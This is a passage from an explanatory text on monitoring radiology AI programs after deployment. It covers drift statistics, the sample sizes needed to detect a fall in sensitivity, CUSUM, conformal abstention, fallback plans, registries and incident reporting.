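In the NHS breast screening study, Kelly and colleagues found after only about two weeks that their first thresholds made the AI recall far too many women. Because the AI ran silently, none of the extra recalls led to an unnecessary appointment.

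Two weeks was far too short to check sensitivity. The AI read mammograms from 1,358 women at the first service in that time, and at the rate for the whole live period, only about ten of them would have had a cancer found at screening. Radiologists don't see the AI's output during silent running, so it also can't show how they will respond to the AI, but it is a good time to collect their independent readings, free of automation bias.

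A hospital can repeat the exercise for each update by running the old and new versions on the same scans for a few weeks. Staff then need to look closely only at the scans where the versions disagree. If they run the rest of the chain on both sets of results, they can also see whether the update changes the nodule measurements or the draft reports.

### What to monitor once the program is in use

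A hospital can monitor a program's inputs and outputs, how often radiologists agree with it, and whether its results later prove correct. The measures that give earlier warning are less direct evidence of harm.

| What the hospital checks | Earliest useful warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Hours to days | Changes that the chosen statistics don't measure |
| Output rates | Days to weeks | A rise in missed disease |
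| Agreement with final reports | Weeks | Errors that the AI and the radiologist share |
| Confirmed outcomes | Months to years | Disease in patients whom nobody followed up |

**Input statistics.** Software can record the scanner model, software version, slice thickness, image noise and patient's age for every study, then compare this month's mix with the mix at installation. One common measure, the population stability index, adds up the following over all categories:

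(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose thin-slice scans fall from 80% of chest CTs to 60%, and thicker ones rise from 20% to 40%. The index is 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20. As a rule of thumb, anything from 0.1 to 0.25 is a moderate change. The index measures only how much the mix has changed, not whether the detector does worse on thick slices.

What monitoring detects also depends on which statistics it tracks. A check on software versions could have flagged the Scottish mammography upgrade on its first day, if the DICOM header recorded the new version. A check on average brightness might have missed it, because the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images.

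A service can quickly detect a change in the share of scans that a program flags because every scan counts towards that share. If a screening AI normally recalls 5% of women, the service needs about 185 screens for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%.

The share of scans that a detector flags is a poor indicator of missed disease. Suppose 5% of patients have a clot, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 9.25% of scans. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it still flags 8.75%. If its specificity also falls to 94.5%, the rate returns to about 9.2%. The hospital would see almost no change in the rate, although the detector now misses twice as many clots.

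**Agreement with final reports.** A language model can read each signed report, record whether it mentions a clot, and compare that with the detector's output. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Nina Kottler argues that even private practices can do this on a large scale. She works for a vendor, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, so she has a commercial interest in the claim. She acknowledges that the comparison measures only agreement, not sensitivity or specificity. She proposes having radiologists check a sample of both the agreements and the disagreements, then extrapolating to the rest.

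In an invented example, the detector and the report agree on 9,700 of 10,000 chest CTs and disagree on 300. Radiologists check 100 of the disagreements and find the detector wrong in 60, which suggests about 180 errors among all 300. They also check 200 of the agreements and find one clot that both the detector and the original radiologist had missed, which suggests about 49 shared errors. The method is weakest at estimating these shared errors, and the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 1 to 267.

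Checking more agreements would narrow that range but take more of radiologists' time. Automation bias also inflates the agreement figures, as it did in the earlier example of labels taken from reports. To prevent this, the department could have radiologists read a random 5% of scans before seeing any AI result, and calculate agreement on those scans separately.

**Confirmed outcomes.** Biopsies, repeat scans and cancer registries give the best evidence of who had the disease. That evidence may take a year or more to arrive for a lung nodule, and until the next screening visit for a missed breast cancer. It is also incomplete, because patients with a positive result usually get further tests while many with a negative result don't. False alarms therefore come to light more reliably than misses. If a patient with a missed clot recovers or goes to another hospital, the first hospital may never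 learn of the error.

### How many cancers it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity

Suppose a breast screening AI had a sensitivity of 90% when the service installed it, and the service wants to know if this has fallen to 80%. It uses a two-sided 5% test, meaning that if nothing has changed it will wrongly report a change 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of cancers it needs is

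[1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85.4,

which rounds up to 86. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 8 cancers per 1,000 women, 86 cancers take about 10,750 screens. Smaller falls take much longer to detect.

| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed | Screens needed at 8 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 3,000 |
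| 90% to 80% | 86 | 10,750 |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 39,500 |

A service that screens 30,000 women a year would need more than four months to collect 86 cancers and about 16 months to collect 316. It would then have to wait for cancers not found at screening to be diagnosed. Even the 73 cancers in the live part of the NHS study would have been too few to detect a fall from 90% to 80% with this test.

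The calculation also treats all the women as one group. If only one of four scanners gets an upgrade, the service needs 86 cancers from that scanner, which takes four times as long if the scanners are equally busy. Emergency departments can collect enough cases sooner because disease is more common there. If 5% of patients have clots, 1,720 scans will include about 86 patients with clots.

Testing every week instead of waiting creates false alarms. If nothing changes all year, a test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated on 52 separate weeks, has a 93% chance of giving at least one false alarm. A department that did this for ten programs would get about 26 a year, and staff might start to ignore them.

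A running total, or CUSUM, handles repeated checks better. The service adds 0.69 to the total for each cancer the AI misses and subtracts 0.12 for each one it finds, but never lets the total fall below zero. These amounts are the natural logarithms of 0.20/0.10 and 0.90/0.80, which compare the chances of a miss and a detection at 80% and 90% sensitivity. The total tends to drift back towards zero while sensitivity stays at 90%, but tends to climb if it is 80%. The service investigates when the total passes a set limit. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a slower response, so the service still needs a good number of confirmed cancers.

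### Programs that decline to answer

Monitoring can take months to detect a fault, so it would help if a program could identify scans it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a person, which is called abstention.

One approach is to look for inputs unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. The software takes the numbers a network computes for a scan, such as the 1,024 averages in the chest X-ray network described earlier, and measures their distance from those of typical training scans. In the simplest case, with only one number, training scans might have a mean noise level of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A scan with a noise level of 18 is then four standard deviations away, and the software rejects it. This works well for a scan of the wrong body part, but less well for an ordinary-looking scan with a faint nodule, which the network may misread even though the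 scan is close to the training data.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. If five networks give the woman's nodule scores of 0.91, 0.88, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.89, the program answers. If they give 0.15, 0.80, 0.45, 0.92 and 0.30, it abstains. But networks trained on the same images can learn the same shortcut and agree on a wrong answer.

In conformal prediction, the program gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer. Suppose the hospital wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time and has 999 past scans with known answers.

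1. For each past scan, it computes 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the right answer. A high number means the program did badly.
2. It sorts the 999 numbers and takes the 900th smallest, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Suppose this is 0.7.
3. For a new scan, the program includes every answer for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.7.

If the program gives the woman's scan a 20% probability of a clot, "clot" has a value of 0.8 and "no clot" has a value of 0.2. The program excludes "clot" and outputs "no clot". If the probability is 40%, it keeps both answers, and a radiologist has to decide without the program's help.

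The guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one, which will give both answers more often. It is easy to misread because the error rate covers all scans, including those that get both answers. If 40% of scans get both, the right answer is always included for those scans, so all the errors are among the other 60%. With an overall error rate of 10%, one in six of the definite answers is wrong.

A 90% guarantee across all patients can also hide poor results for the sick ones. If 5% of patients have a clot, a program could leave the right answer out for all of them and still reach 90% overall by including it for 94.7% of the rest. Calibrating separately on scans that show a clot makes the guarantee apply to those patients.

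It also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new scan comes from the same mix of scanners and patients as the calibration scans. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. In the earlier mammography example, the scores of women with cancer had a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 1. A method calibrated to include "cancer" for 90% of these women would include it for every score above 1.62. If a new scanner lowers all scores by 0.4, the method includes "cancer" for only 81% of the women who have it, and the program gives no warning. The service could recalibrate on the new scanner, but it would need more than 12,000 screens to collect 99 cancers.

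Results from chest X-ray models suggest that abstaining helps less than a hospital might hope. In the heat-map study of X-rays from Hanoi, dropping the half of the flags with the lowest model confidence still left 42% of the remaining flags false. Software also needs a sensible output for uncertain cases. The longer workflow that Yang and colleagues tested tended to output "normal" when its steps disagreed, but reporting the case as undecided would have given a radiologist reason to look.

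Abstentions also add up across a network. If six programs each decline 5% of scans independently, about 26% of scans will lack at least one result. Combining programs weakens their guarantees too. If the nodule detector and the measuring program each have a 90% guarantee, the hospital can count on both being right for only 80% of scans, because in the worst case their errors never fall on the same scan.

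### Falling back

A hospital should decide in advance when to stop using a program, who can stop it and how patients will get their results in the meantime. It might pause the clot detector if the weekly share of flagged scans doubles, or if radiologists find two missed clots in the main arteries within a month. Night staff need the authority to pause it without waiting for the vendor. The societies asked in 2019 for a mechanism that stops a model when its outputs change. From August 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to suspend a high-risk system and notify its maker if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

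Stopping one program may disrupt others. If the hospital switches off the nodule detector, the measuring program receives no nodules to measure, and the report-writing program must not treat the missing measurement as a sign that there is no nodule. Its draft should state that no program checked for nodules.

Restoring an earlier version is often the quickest fix after a bad update. The hospital needs a working copy of the old version, the right to use it, and the thresholds and routing rules that went with it. If the measuring program has changed since, restoring only the old detector could create a new mismatch between the two. The old version may also have a security flaw that the update fixed, so the hospital may have to choose between the less accurate update and the less secure old version.

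The faulty version's results also remain in patients' records. If it ran for three weeks on 40 chest CTs a day, staff may need to reread up to 840 scans. A log of which version processed each scan lets them find those patients and start with the ones whose scores were near the threshold.

The last resort is to read without AI, which requires enough staff. Based on Kelly and colleagues' simulation, services that had replaced their second readers with the AI would need 87% more human readings before arbitration if it stopped. A drop in arbitration would offset only a small part of that increase. A screening service could delay its results for a few days, but an emergency department can't wait that long to find clots. If its triage software stops, someone has to look through the worklist for urgent patients.

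A service that has given up its second readers therefore can't rely on this fallback unless it has arranged cover from other staff. Radiologists also need to stay in practice. The random 5% of scans they read before seeing the AI's result would help, as would planned days without AI.

### Standards, registries, recalls and incident reports

Much of this work depends on voluntary professional standards, such as the five societies' 2024 guidance. Through its ARCH-AI programme, the American College of Radiology also recognises departments that keep a list of their AI software, test it before use and monitor it afterwards. A small hospital with one physicist and no data scientist may find even these steps hard.

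Registries such as the College's Assess-AI, which compares AI results with radiologists' reports across many sites, can help by pooling results. Suppose 20 hospitals each screen 5,000 women a year and find 40 cancers. One hospital would need more than two years to collect 86 cancers, but all 20 together would need about six weeks. Pooling works for a fault that affects every hospital, such as a bad software update. But if sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one hospital because of its own scanner, the pooled figure falls only to 89.5%. To detect that kind of fault, the registry has to report each hospital's results separately, and each hospital would again need more than two years to collect 86 cancers.

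When a manufacturer finds a fault, it may issue a recall. For software, this often means a correction or a warning, and the hospital may keep using the product. The notice covers only that company's device, so a hospital that learns its nodule detector misplaces marks has to work out for itself which measurements, reports and follow-up appointments relied on those marks.

Recalls depend partly on users reporting problems. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that harmed nobody. In Europe, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. The European Commission's proposed reform would extend this to 30 days for certain incidents, according to a companion article in Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*.

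These systems are suited to devices that break visibly. If a detector misses a nodule and the radiologist misses it too, the patient's cancer may be found two years later by a doctor who may not know that AI was involved. Even a hospital that suspects the AI may be unable to tell which program was at fault or which manufacturer to notify.

The American patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) points out that healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools give wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient. In August 2026, ECRI expanded its reporting network, which has collected reports of medical device problems since 1972, to cover suspected AI errors and near misses. Reporting is free and confidential, and ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found.

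ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, although many respondents have jobs that involve similar checks. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey covered healthcare AI in general, and respondents had most often encountered programs that write notes during consultations. It also counted people rather than uses of AI, so it can't provide an error rate for radiology.
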